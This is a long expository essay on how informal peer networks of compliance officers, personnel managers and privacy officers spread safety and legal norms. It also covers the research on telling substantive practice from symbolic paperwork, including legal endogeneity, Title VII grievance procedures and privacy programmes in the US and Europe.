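# Informal peer networks of compliance officers and the spread of safety norms

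## Compliance officers, their informal networks, and how to tell practice from paperwork

A compliance officer's job is to see that an organisation follows the law, outside rules and its own policies. Banks, hospitals, universities, factories and public agencies employ compliance officers, often under another title, such as safety manager or privacy officer. Few of them have a manual that settles the hard cases, so they ask people who do the same job at other organisations. Those who keep in touch this way, without any formal mandate, form an informal peer network.

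What compliance officers learn through these ties varies widely. One safety manager may learn from a counterpart how to stop a recurring injury, while another may get a well-written policy that goes into a binder and changes nothing. Both can be called "best practice", and they can look identical from outside the organisation. Researchers in law, sociology and medicine have used very different methods to study whether peer networks mainly spread protection or mainly spread documents.

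### The job

Sampson (2023), in *Good People Doing Bad Things*, dates the modern form of the compliance officer's job to 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission issued guidelines for punishing organisations convicted of federal crimes. A judge works out a culpability score, which rises with the severity of the crime and the size of the organisation, and subtracts three points if the organisation already had an effective compliance and ethics programme. Such a programme includes written standards, staff training, continuous monitoring and protection for employees who report wrongdoing. Sampson, an anthropologist who attended officers' courses and conferences between 2013 and 2016, describes how the American guidelines became a model in Europe and elsewhere, although they have no legal force there. The discount gave companies a reason to have a programme they could show to a prosecutor, but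 less of a reason to make sure it worked.

Compliance officers train staff, watch for risks, and investigate and correct violations. Baer (2025), in *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World*, describes them as conduits who move information between the shop floor, the board, outside lawyers and the government. In Baer's account, compliance is a network of officers, consultants, lawyers and regulators, and it is useful because it quickly gets news of wrongdoing to people who can act on it. Ties between officers at different firms are part of that network. Baer's argument is theoretical, drawing on network sociology and legal scholarship. It gives good reason to think that information moves through the network, but much less reason to think that what officers learn this way is worth copying.

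### Why officers turn to counterparts

Baer points out that there is no single body of "compliance law." Obligations come from accounting statutes, prosecutors' policies, court decisions on directors' duties and the rules of particular industries, and companies have wide discretion over how to meet them. One rule for American investment advisers requires written policies "reasonably designed to prevent" violations and leaves the adviser to work out what that means. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2020) observes that regulators will probably judge the design after a violation, when a sensible choice can look careless. The obvious way for an officer to judge beforehand what counts as reasonable is to look at what comparable firms do. Under Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, these common practices can come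 to define what courts accept as compliance.

Regulators publish guidance, but much of the useful detail is in deficiency letters, the private correspondence in which examiners tell a firm what it got wrong. The bar association's compliance committee wanted regulators to publish anonymised findings. Without them, the quickest way for compliance officers to learn what examiners object to is to ask someone they know who has received a letter.

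Personal liability increases the need. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, fined Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million for failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. Haider later settled for $250,000 and a three-year bar from compliance work in the money-transfer business. Officers may be more troubled by the smaller case of David Osunkwo, an outside compliance chief for two investment firms, who relied on the chief investment officer's estimate of assets when preparing a regulatory filing. The filing overstated the assets by nearly $120 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, fined Osunkwo $30,000 and suspended him.

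The standard for charging compliance officers is also hard to pin down. In 2015 the SEC's head of enforcement, Andrew Ceresney, said the agency charges officers who take part in misconduct, obstruct its staff or show a "wholesale failure" to do the job. Three years later the SEC upheld sanctions on another officer, Thaddeus North, for failing "meaningfully" to implement a programme, which the committee read as a broader standard. In surveys by the law firm DLA Piper, 74% of compliance chiefs were at least somewhat concerned about their own liability. The committee speaks for the people at risk and prepared the document with industry groups, so its alarm should be discounted somewhat. It concedes that there were few cases in recent years against officers who had arguably acted in good faith.

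Still, worry about liability is enough to make compliance officers call their peers, and it also affects what they ask for. In one case against an investment adviser, Pekin Singer, the SEC brought no charge against a compliance officer who had repeatedly requested more resources and raised problems with superiors. The committee wants regulators to weigh whether a written policy existed and whether anyone monitored it. The risk of liability therefore gives officers good reason to keep records, whether or not those records make anyone else safer.

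Officers can also be isolated at work. In a 2016 survey by the accounting firm PwC, only 35% of respondents said their compliance chief helped develop or implement corporate strategy. Sampson describes officers as informal deputies of the regulator inside the company, with a duty to the authorities that can clash with loyalty to the employer. Some colleagues resent the extra checks. An officer can hardly ask the sales director whether the director's own bonus scheme invites bribery. Somebody in the same post at another firm may be the only person who understands the question and has no stake in the answer.

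Compliance officers also lack a clear measure of whether their programmes work. Baer cites the legal scholars Todd Haugh and Suneal Bedi, who argue that most companies treat avoiding legal liability as the main goal of their programmes and that nobody can reasonably measure it. The German engineering group Siemens, which Sampson uses as an example, reported 653 compliance cases for 2014, of which 195 led to disciplinary action. Those figures don't show whether the programme worked, because more cases could mean more wrongdoing or more employees who trust the reporting line. An officer who cannot judge a programme from such numbers can at least compare it with those of other companies.

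### Where the exchange happens

The simplest way for compliance officers to share information is to call someone who has met the same problem. On mailing lists they can ask dozens of people at once, and in closed meetings they can speak more frankly than on a public panel. Consultants carry material from client to client. Officers who change employers take their procedures and contacts with them, and Baer notes that the advisory industry consists partly of former compliance officers and regulators. Baer also uses sociology's distinction between strong ties, which are close and repeated, and weak ties, which are casual and sporadic. Weak ties are useful because they reach people who know different things. Two officers who talk every week probably share most of their information already, but an acquaintance in another industry may have seen something new.

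Associations are the formal side of the profession. According to Sampson, the Society for Corporate Compliance and Ethics has over 6,000 members and the Health Care Compliance Association has over 11,000. Sampson attended association meetings with up to 1,300 people and reports that one three-day conference cost $1,800. Participants earn points towards a certificate. A few large vendors sell software and training modules at the meetings, adapting the same modules for one client after another. Regulators also take part. In 2019, the SEC's examination office announced a pilot series of regional roundtables with compliance chiefs.

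Compliance officers can form informal ties through a professional association, but membership is not itself such a tie. Two people have an informal tie if, for example, they met in the coffee queue at an event and still call each other two years later. Researchers can count members, but nobody keeps a record of those calls, so studies often use membership as a proxy for contact. Much of the older theory is even further removed from evidence of contact. Owen-Smith and Powell note in *Networks and Institutions* that many studies of institutions simply presume that professional networks carry appropriate practice from one organisation to another.

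### Practice and paperwork

On a metal press, a guard that keeps the operator's hands out while the press closes is a substantive practice, meaning a way of working that changes people's exposure to harm. A signed record that the operator attended a safety talk is a paperwork convention, meaning a shared form, policy, title or procedure that shows compliance whether or not the work changes. An inspector may ask to see both, but only losing the guard would make the operator less safe.

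A safety measure counts as practice if it changes how people work, whether it is a piece of equipment or a document. Operators sometimes tie back a machine guard because it slows them down, and then it protects nobody. A permit can change the work if maintenance staff must complete it before reaching into a press and the power stays off until a second person has checked the lock and signed. Dropping that form would remove a step from the job, and someone could lose a hand.

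Offices, codes and hotlines are harder to classify, because the same arrangement can be either practice or paperwork. Baer describes whistleblower programmes that are "pretty on paper, but ineffective on the ground", in companies where officials sit on reports or managers quietly make life miserable for the people who file them. Sampson's example is Rolls-Royce, which introduced a 34-page ethics code in May 2018, about a year after agreeing to pay £671 million to British, American and Brazilian authorities to avoid criminal charges for bribery. To tell whether the code is practice or paperwork, one would have to know whether the people who negotiate contracts now do it differently, which one can't learn from reading the code.

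### Why organisations grow alike on paper

Walter Powell noticed business students changing into muted suits in the bathrooms before job interviews, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. Observations like this led to DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field so similar. Organisations yield to the state and to others they depend on, they imitate one another when they are unsure what to do, and their professionals share training, associations and ideas of good practice. Growing alike through the influence of professionals is called normative isomorphism.

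Compliance officers fit the description, but no American state licenses them as it does lawyers. Baer draws on the law professor James Fanto, who calls the profession incomplete for this reason. Without a licensing board, more of the decision about what a competent officer should know falls to associations, certificate courses and peers. Under normative isomorphism, officers' compliance programmes should converge, though the programme they converge on may not do any good.

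Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why a formal programme may not change practice. They argued that organisations gain legitimacy by adopting the offices, programmes and techniques their society regards as proper, whether or not these are immediately effective. Using an accepted technique, for example, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", a benefit close to a compliance officer's concerns. But accepted procedures often get in the way of the work. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means letting "gaps between their formal structures and actual work activities" open up and relying on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. A local administrator in communist Romania told Sampson that he followed some decrees from above to the letter, and "others I just put in the desk drawer and forget about".

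Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test, so decoupling is a possibility to check for in each case. A programme can also fail in other ways. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the usual idea of decoupling is too narrow, because an organisation may carry out its policy faithfully and still fail if the policy does not serve its purpose. For example, every operator may attend a safety talk that teaches them nothing that helps keep their hands out of a press.

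### Three questions, and why they are hard to answer

Assessing the spread of a safety norm through a peer network therefore involves three questions: whether contact with peers led to adoption, whether adoption changed the work, and whether the changed work reduced harm. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

The effect of contact between compliance officers is hard to separate from other reasons organisations adopt a practice. Firms that send people to conferences may already be larger, richer or under closer scrutiny. Regulation can also influence many firms at once. After 1991, American companies had the same reason to set up compliance programmes whether or not their officers knew one another. Vendors can sell identical modules to two firms whose officers have never met. Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence that a practice spread through contact. *Isomorphism, Diffusion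 and Decoupling*, a review of this research, found that many empirical studies treated similarity as the cause of a practice's spread, whereas the original theory treated it as a possible result.

Event-history analysis, a common tool for this problem, follows organisations over time and estimates what raises or lowers the chance that one without a practice will adopt it in a given year. Suppose that, among firms without a certain policy, 20 in 100 with ties to an association adopt it this year, against 10 in 100 without ties. Researchers then estimate how much of that difference remains after adjusting for size, industry and legal pressure. They can adjust only for what they have recorded. If a chief executive pays the association's conference fee and approves the policy because she cares about safety, and the researchers have no record of that concern, the conference will look more influential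 than it was.

Finding out whether adopting a programme changed the work requires observing the work. Companies seldom invite that, and Sampson found some informants reluctant to reveal the inner workings of firms with strict confidentiality rules. A survey is cheaper, but it usually goes to the person who runs the programme. Honest mistakes are a bigger worry than lies. Baer cites the legal scholar Donald Langevoort, who traces much corporate misbehaviour to "the ability of normal people in stressful environments to distort and rationalize". On that view, executives can sincerely believe that their firm follows its own rules when it does not. A programme can then spread from firm to firm on the basis of such answers, without anyone having evidence that it works.

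Serious accidents are often too rare to show whether a practice reduces harm. Suppose one plant in a thousand has a serious accident each year and a new practice halves the risk. A researcher who follows 200 plants for five years should expect one accident without the practice and half an accident with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Organisations also often adopt programmes just after a scandal, as Rolls-Royce did, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway, so a before-and-after comparison makes the programme look more effective than it is. Injury counts can also hide an improvement, because a factory that starts taking reports seriously may record more injuries the following year even though fewer people got hurt.

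## Personnel managers and American civil rights law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't define discrimination or explain how to avoid it. In most large organisations, personnel managers had to work this out, and over the next two decades they settled on a fairly standard set of measures, none of which Title VII required. They wrote grievance procedures for employees who had no union, opened equal opportunity offices, and replaced supervisors' discretion with job descriptions and written performance evaluations.

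The sociologist Lauren Edelman built the theory of legal endogeneity on this case and set it out in full in *Working Law* (2016). The theory holds that part of a law's content comes from the organisations it governs, and it describes how this happens in six steps. The process begins with an ambiguous law. Professionals tell employers what the law requires, often exaggerating the danger. Employers then adopt symbolic structures, which are offices, policies or procedures that signal attention to law, whether or not they are effective. Managers reinterpret the law as a matter of good management. When an employee sues, the lawyers bring the structures into the case. Finally, judges defer to the structures, treating the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer complied.

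### A ban without instructions

The early law was weak as well as vague. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, could at first only negotiate with employers, so workers had to bring their own lawsuits. An executive order of 1965 told federal contractors to take "affirmative action", but *The Legalization of the Workplace* (Sutton, Dobbin and colleagues, 1994) describes hardly any enforcement for some years. This changed around 1972. The government began to require workforce statistics and affirmative action plans from contractors in 1970, the Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that plaintiffs need not prove an intent to discriminate, and Congress let the EEOC sue in 1972. Employers then had much more to fear from the law but were not much clearer about what would satisfy a judge.

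Courts and agencies mostly looked at procedure, so an employer who could show a good-faith effort had an advantage. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, argues that employers who needed to look fair modeled their procedures on the public legal system, where a citizen can appeal an official's decision. A grievance procedure gives employees a similar right at work. The law did not require one, but an employer could cite it when a regulator, a newspaper or an employee complained.

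### What the personnel journals advised

Professional framing is the easiest step to document because much of it is in print. David Ewing reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1971, after a survey of 3,453 subscribers, that businessmen increasingly disliked firing people without a hearing. By 1982 Ewing was making a financial case for due process. He wrote that its out-of-pocket costs were "peanuts", that its only real drawback was the wounded pride of overruled managers, and that attorneys thought a fair internal hearing would help in court. Another author recommended grievance procedures in 1969 because they would offset one of the main attractions of a union.

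Sutton and colleagues reviewed the same kind of literature and found that personnel experts stressed how confusing the law was, argued that companies should therefore upgrade the personnel function, and recommended procedural fairness as the remedy. A 1977 article called for a grievance system so that employees could resolve complaints without going to outside bodies such as the EEOC. Another article, drawing on a poll of federal compliance officers, recommended a formal complaint procedure as a sign of good faith.

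The people giving this advice stood to gain from it, since a personnel manager who persuades the board that the law is dangerous and complicated will probably get more staff and more influence. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *The Inflated Threat of Wrongful Discharge*, found that personnel and legal writers typically overstated the risk that a dismissed employee would win in court. The writers may have been sincere, because someone who hears mostly about lawsuits, and seldom about uncontested dismissals, could easily overestimate the danger.

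### Who adopted, and what counted as a tie

To find out which firms had followed journal advice to adopt grievance procedures, researchers had to define such procedures strictly. Many firms had open-door policies, some of them written in the staff handbook, but these gave nobody the power to overturn the boss. Edelman therefore counted only written policies under which at least two higher levels of management could review a decision.

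Edelman used a sample of 52 organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, which the researchers had picked from the yellow pages for variety. They ranged from 30 employees to more than 100,000. Personnel directors were interviewed to establish when each organisation had created its procedures. By 1983, 34 of the 52 had at least one procedure for nonunion employees, for a total of 45. Of the 43 with known dates, 10 came from the century or so before the Civil Rights Act, 8 from the following decade and 25 from the final eight years or so. An event-history analysis showed that public bodies and private firms with substantial federal contracts adopted procedures faster than other private firms, with the contractors doing so at about 3.2 times the rate.

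Sutton and colleagues had a larger and better sample. They contacted 620 employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia, chosen at random within 13 sectors, and analysed 279 of them over the years 1955 to 1985. In that period, the share with a grievance procedure rose from 4% to 49% for nonunion salaried staff and from 5% to 47% for nonunion hourly staff. No employer in the sample reported dropping a procedure, although many had dropped time clocks, dress codes and suggestion boxes. This fits the idea that grievance procedures cost little to keep and would look bad to abolish.

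The two studies disagree about timing and about the effect of federal contracts. Edelman dates the start of rapid adoption to the years just after 1964, while Sutton and colleagues put it after 1972, when enforcement became stronger. In their data, employers adopted procedures for salaried staff nearly five times as fast in 1973–79 as before, other things equal. Edelman's own counts seem to me to fit the later date at least as well, since most of the procedures arrived after 1975. Federal contracts mattered a good deal in the Bay Area but made no difference in the three-state sample.

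Both studies use proxies for professional ties. Edelman uses the creation of new personnel offices, reasoning that such an office exposes an organisation to the profession. The estimated effect appears only after 1975, and it reaches conventional significance only when the weaker variables are dropped from the model. Sutton and colleagues use whether the employer had a personnel office and whether it kept a labour attorney on retainer. For salaried staff, a personnel office was associated with an adoption rate about 1.5 times as high, and an attorney with one about 2.3 times as high.

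Having a personnel office or an attorney on retainer doesn't show that people at different organisations talked to each other. A personnel office has someone whose job includes writing procedures, but that person might write one without ever calling a counterpart elsewhere. An attorney on retainer connects an employer to a profession, but through an adviser who serves many clients rather than a peer. If the larger estimate is the better guide, lawyers may have spread more of the news than fellow personnel managers did.

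Sutton and colleagues also tracked disciplinary hearings, which unions had long written into their contracts, and found no reliable link between these hearings and either personnel offices or attorneys. If personnel offices simply produced more rules of every kind, hearings should have spread with them. The check is partial, because the estimate for personnel offices is only slightly smaller for hearings than for salaried grievance procedures, and both estimates are imprecise. The contrast is therefore convincing mainly for attorneys.

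Edelman's interviews provide the closest thing to direct evidence of contact. Some employers with labour troubles hired a personnel manager who had already introduced newer methods elsewhere, and a few let that person make policy without review. Respondents repeatedly praised workshops, often run by lawyers, that explained federal rules. At a two-day workshop Edelman attended, one speaker spent more than half an hour on the advantages of grievance procedures, including fewer lawsuits, better morale and an appearance of fairness. This is good evidence that job moves and meetings spread the idea, but it doesn't show how many of the 45 procedures were adopted that way.

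Respondents could give a reason for only 22 of those procedures. They cited the legal environment for 11, fairness or propriety for 10 and employee morale for 6, sometimes giving more than one reason. Imitating another employer isn't among the categories, though respondents may not have remembered, or wanted to admit, where they got a policy.

Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, drew on a national survey of 346 organisations and compared the spread of equal opportunity grievance procedures with the personnel literature and federal court decisions. They argue that the personnel profession first promoted the procedures as protection against liability, employers then adopted them, and courts later accepted that they gave such protection. Their evidence about the profession comes largely from its publications, which show what personnel managers could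 have read. They infer that managers read this material or heard the same thing from colleagues.

The main rival explanation is that employers adopted grievance procedures to keep unions out. Edelman found that neither the level of unionisation nor a failed organising drive affected adoption. In the larger sample, employers with a union contract adopted procedures for nonunion salaried staff at roughly a quarter of the rate of others. Some firms may well have adopted a procedure to avoid a union, and Sutton and colleagues leave that possibility open. Legal pressure could still explain why those firms chose this method over a cruder one.

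### From rights to management problems

The fourth step happens inside the organisation, after adoption. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints for employers. They tended to see civil rights law as a general standard of fairness, much the same as good management. They wanted to restore smooth working relations and often recast discrimination claims as ordinary managerial problems.

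If a woman complains that her supervisor promotes only men, a handler who treats the complaint as a personality clash may move her to another department. She may be glad of the transfer, and the complaint will be marked resolved. But nobody will have checked whom the supervisor promotes, and the next woman in the department will face the same obstacle.

The design of the procedures made this more likely. Nonunion procedures seldom gave employees protections common in union ones, such as a representative or a final appeal to an outside arbitrator. Several of Edelman's respondents volunteered that employees rarely used the procedures, though Edelman collected no systematic figures on use. Low use could mean that employees had little to complain about, but fear of retaliation is at least as plausible an explanation. The interviews with handlers show how they thought about complaints, but not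 how often a complainant with a good case went without a remedy.

A complaint handler who thinks in terms of fairness can help an employee whose treatment was unfair but legal, which a court cannot do. But this approach disadvantages employees who were treated illegally, because nobody identifies the treatment as illegal.

### The procedure goes to court

An employer with a grievance procedure will cite it when an employee sues, arguing that the employee could have complained internally and didn't, or that someone heard the complaint and dealt with it. The employee's lawyer can use the procedure against the employer by showing that the employer ignored its own rules. Either way, the judge must consider the procedure.

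The Supreme Court first considered whether an anti-discrimination policy and grievance procedure protect an employer in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986). Mechelle Vinson, a bank employee, said that her supervisor had harassed her for years. The bank replied that it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that Vinson had never used. The Court did not accept that these automatically protected the bank. The procedure apparently required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. But the Court thought the procedure relevant, and suggested that the bank's argument would have been stronger if the procedure had encouraged victims to come forward, which personnel managers could take as guidance for writing their own procedures.

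Twelve years later the Court turned the idea into a rule in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided on the same day in June 1998. An employer is liable when a supervisor harasses a subordinate. But if the harassment did not lead to a concrete job action such as dismissal or demotion, the employer can escape liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. Showing that the employee ignored a complaint procedure "will normally suffice" to prove the second point.

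The grievance procedure, once an idea in journal articles, had now become a legal defence. In *Ellerth* the Court even wrote that Title VII aims to encourage "antiharassment policies and effective grievance mechanisms", which the text of 1964 does not mention. This is a very clear example of legal endogeneity.

The Court did not simply defer to employers in these rulings. Boca Raton lost because it had never circulated its anti-harassment policy to its lifeguards, including Beth Ann Faragher, and the Court held that this was not reasonable care. Burlington, whose policy Kimberly Ellerth knew about but had not used, got a chance to prove the defence. The idea also reached the justices through the EEOC, whose 1980 guidelines had urged employers to prevent harassment and tell employees how to raise it. The agency may have endorsed these practices because they were common or because they seemed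 sensible, and the rulings alone don't show which.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examines a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 to see whether judges in general became more deferential. It distinguishes judges who merely refer to an organisational structure, judges who treat it as relevant to whether discrimination occurred, and judges who defer to it, inferring fair treatment from its presence without asking whether it works. Deference grew over the period and was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required judges to assess features of an organisation that they could not observe directly.

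Judges would naturally refer to procedures somewhat more often once most large employers had them. Deference is stronger evidence, because a judge can discuss a procedure and still examine it. The study does not measure professional ties, so it bears only on the last step of the theory, not on how the structures spread. Written opinions also cover only a small and unusual share of disputes, and the sample ends a year after the 1998 rulings.

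### Whether the workplace changed

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined which equal opportunity measures were followed by greater diversity among managers. They combined the workforce reports that 708 private workplaces filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002 and a survey of when each workplace adopted particular programmes. They used these data to compare the share of white women, Black women and Black men among managers before and after adoption, allowing for national trends and differences between workplaces.

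Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff, which make somebody responsible for results, preceded the broadest gains. Mentoring and networking programmes, which address the isolation of women and minority employees, had modest effects. Diversity training and evaluations that scored managers on diversity had the least effect, though both did better in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible for results. Some programmes had stronger effects among employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, who usually assign compliance to a particular manager.

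These results are associations. Comparing each workplace with its own past removes fixed differences between companies, but not a change in senior managers' attitudes that led to both the committee and the promotions. Such a change could also lead to training, yet training shows little benefit, so companies' general good intentions don't easily explain the difference between committees and training.

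The results for the grievance procedure itself are worse. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs*, followed 805 companies over 32 years. They had no direct count of harassment, so they tracked the number of women managers, reasoning that women often leave after being harassed and that a programme that works should therefore increase that number. The number fell after companies introduced harassment grievance procedures. It also fell after training for all employees, but rose after training that taught managers to spot trouble and step in. Results varied with how many women already held management jobs.

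The presence of women in management is an indirect measure, and a company might introduce a procedure because it already had a serious problem. But surveys of complainants support the same conclusion, finding that procedures often provoke retaliation and leave the person who complained dissatisfied. An employee who knows this may reasonably keep quiet. Under the 1998 rule, she can then lose her lawsuit because she did not complain.

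### When symbolic structures work

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, by the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec (2003), extends the pessimistic view well beyond employment. Many fields of American law give companies discounts for compliance programmes similar to the one in the 1991 sentencing guidelines, but Krawiec finds little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. If courts can't tell a working programme from one that exists only for show, companies will buy the cheaper one. The law then deters too little, and companies spend a lot of money on programmes that don't work.

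That argument fits the grievance procedure fairly well, but it fits diversity committees and staff much less well, although on paper these look just as symbolic. Catherine Albiston, another legal scholar and a co-author of the 2011 study, has asked the more useful question of when symbolic structures work. Legal endogeneity explains why employers adopt a structure and why judges come to trust it, and both can happen whether or not the structure does any good. The judicial deference it describes is troubling chiefly because judges trust good and bad structures alike.

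Edelman's 1990 article already suggested that personnel staff may become a constituency for employee rights inside the organisation, partly to protect their own jobs and partly because they come to believe in the ideals they administer. A company can hire an equal opportunity officer for show and find that she takes the job seriously. Her influence will depend on her authority over promotions and on whether anyone outside the company checks its numbers, which is consistent with the stronger results among employers under federal affirmative action rules.

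Some practices spread more easily than others among personnel managers. A grievance procedure is easy to copy because a workshop speaker can hand out a model text and a new hire can bring one from the last job. Responsibility for results is harder to pass on because a personnel manager who admires another company's diversity committee still has to persuade senior managers to sit on one and answer for what it finds.

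## Chief privacy officers in the United States and Europe

A chief privacy officer, usually called a data protection officer in Europe, advises a company on what it may do with the personal information it holds about customers and employees. Privacy officers are a better case than personnel managers for the first of the three questions. Edelman, Sutton and their colleagues had to infer professional contact among personnel managers from signs such as a lawyer on retainer, but two Berkeley professors, Bamberger and Mulligan, asked privacy officers directly where they get their ideas, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) and later work. There is more dispute over whether those ideas change the work, because a law professor who talked to engineers heard a much gloomier account than the officers gave.

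### From a handful of people to a profession

In a 1994 study of seven American companies, H. Jeff Smith found that the companies left privacy to middle managers and that senior executives rarely asked about it. "And we don't usually know the right answer, we just try something," one manager said. Bamberger and Mulligan use the study as their baseline in *Privacy in Europe* (2013). The first chief privacy officers appeared around the time of Smith's study. The legal scholar Daniel Solove writes that there were only a handful at first and that nobody knew what they did.

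The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) had more than 12,000 members by 2013, 25,000 by 2015 and more than 50,000 by 2019. It runs conferences and training, and awards certificates in privacy law, privacy programme management and privacy technology.

Much of the growth in Europe came from legislation. German law has required many companies to appoint a data protection officer since the 1970s. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, extended a similar duty to public bodies and some companies across the EU. It also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

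Europe probably had considerably fewer privacy professionals than the roughly 500,000 that *Who Governs Data in the AI Era* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) reports within a year of the regulation taking effect. In one of the articles that paper cites, the 500,000 are organisations that had registered an officer, and one outside lawyer can be the registered officer for dozens of small firms.

American companies had no general duty to appoint a privacy officer, but many did. This makes them the more interesting case for studying what professional contact can do without a legal requirement.

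### Whom the researchers asked

Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American privacy officers first, then officers in Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. They did the first round of interviews between 2008 and 2012, mostly in person, and each lasted 90 to 135 minutes. By 2013 they had done more than sixty. The total for their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) passed 100, including interviews with engineers, regulators and lawyers.

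Bamberger and Mulligan chose the officers by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates, consultants and journalists to name the people whom others in the field look to for best practice. Most of those named worked for large companies. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that the interviews therefore describe leaders and can't be generalised to ordinary firms. They also read organisation charts and training materials and talked to managers and engineers in the same companies, so they did not rely only on what the officers told them.

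Officers recommended by experts across the field almost certainly know many people in it. Choosing officers this way will therefore make peers seem important, even if the typical officer at a mid-sized firm has never called a counterpart.

The researchers were also fairly close to the profession. Intel and Nokia helped pay for the project, along with the US National Science Foundation and a consumer privacy fund, and the IAPP helped develop it. When the book came out, the association posted a video, *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, in which Mulligan told privacy professionals that the policy debate had overlooked them: "They missed you." The interviews may still be accurate, but neither the researchers nor their subjects had much reason to play down the profession's importance.

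### What officers got from one another

American officers said that they spent about half their time with people outside the company, including regulators, advocates and other privacy officers. One said that they had to borrow from other companies' work because hardly anyone outside the profession understood the subject, so a request for $500,000 to research customer consent would fail. Officers at companies with large programmes, such as Microsoft and Procter & Gamble, shared what they had learned. Another officer thought that companies shared willingly because protecting personal information is worth more to an industry than to any single firm in it.

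A German officer described an informal group of thirteen, mostly from very large companies, who met about every six months. Between meetings, they talked whenever one of them had a problem that another might have solved. Officers at smaller companies relied more on industry associations, because many of them had no colleague in the same job.

German officers also said openly that they wanted peers' help in defending their decisions. One said that the law doesn't give all the answers and that comparing notes helps to establish "the proper defense line". In this view, an officer should ask colleagues what seems feasible and settle on an industry position before going to the regulator, who may ask for too much. If something goes wrong, the company can at least reply that "all the others do the same".

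A privacy officer might call a counterpart to ask how long other companies keep records of employees' web browsing. She may hear about a system that deletes them after a week, or she may hear that everyone keeps them for two years and decide that two years is safe. Either answer reduces her company's legal risk, but only the first helps protect employees' privacy.

French officers had begun to organise only a few years before the interviews, and all of them now considered professional associations important. One pointed out that an officer with a question about health data could contact the officer at a hospital. The French association's working groups could also take awkward questions to the regulator without revealing which company had raised them.

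One newly appointed French officer planned to build privacy impact analysis into the company's technology projects, an idea the officer got at an IAPP conference in Brussels. Such an analysis is a structured review of how a new project could harm the people whose data it uses. This case traces a specific practice from a conference to a particular company, which the studies of grievance procedures could not do. But the officer also expected the next European regulation to require such reviews, so the company might well have adopted them a little later without the conference.

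Spain had a much weaker network. One officer complained that only 200 people had joined a privacy association in a market of two million companies, and some officers had little or no contact with others in the field. The exceptions worked in high-tech firms, belonged to international networks and were trying to do more than the law required. However, the two officers with the most ambitious programmes both credited an American connection inside their own company, so peers may not explain why their programmes went further.

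### From consent forms to customers' expectations

Privacy law in many countries relies on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their information and they agree. This can easily become a formality. Suppose the terms of a map app, which almost nobody reads, allow the company to sell its users' location records. A user's employer could buy the records and learn which clinic she visited, and the company would still have her consent on file.

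Bamberger and Mulligan's main claim about the United States is that leading companies had moved beyond such forms and were asking what customers would expect. Every American officer mentioned customers' expectations in some way, and one said that "the law in privacy will only get you so far".

Their explanation starts with the weakness of American law, which has privacy rules for particular sectors such as health and credit but no general statute. In 1995 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, began to hold workshops on the effects of the internet. It later brought privacy cases under its general power to act against "unfair and deceptive" practices. Companies could not be sure in advance what the agency would consider unfair, so they could no longer feel safe just because they had followed the letter of their own privacy notices.

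Advocacy groups used the workshops to publicise practices they disliked, and filed complaints that the agency could take up. By then forty-five states had passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked, so lapses that might have stayed private became news stories that an officer could show to the board. Through the IAPP and their own contacts, officers learned how well-regarded companies were responding, and similar practices spread across industries.

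Uncertainty gave the officers power, as it had done for personnel managers after the Civil Rights Act. One officer's bosses said they wanted "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means". The leading companies put their privacy officers in senior management and trained people inside the business units to spot problems early. One company had twenty people working only on privacy and another 300 who handled it as part of their ordinary jobs.

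The explanation is plausible, but Bamberger and Mulligan reconstructed it from leaders' recollections and the public record. The FTC's activism, the breach laws, the growth of online business and the rise of the profession all came within about fifteen years, and interviews can't separate their effects. A comparison with similar companies whose officers had little contact with their peers would help, but the sample includes only well-connected leaders. The interviews are best at showing how officers' own thinking changed, but an engineer who decides how long an app stores location records may never have heard that customers' expectations matter.

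### Why Germany resembled the United States

Bamberger and Mulligan were surprised to find that leading companies in Germany and the United States ran their privacy programmes in much the same way, despite very different privacy laws. At the time, German law required a data protection officer in any company where more than nine people processed personal data by computer. The officer reported directly to the company's management, which could not punish them for doing the job. The German privacy leaders all dealt regularly with the board, and several had trained staff in the business units, like their American counterparts.

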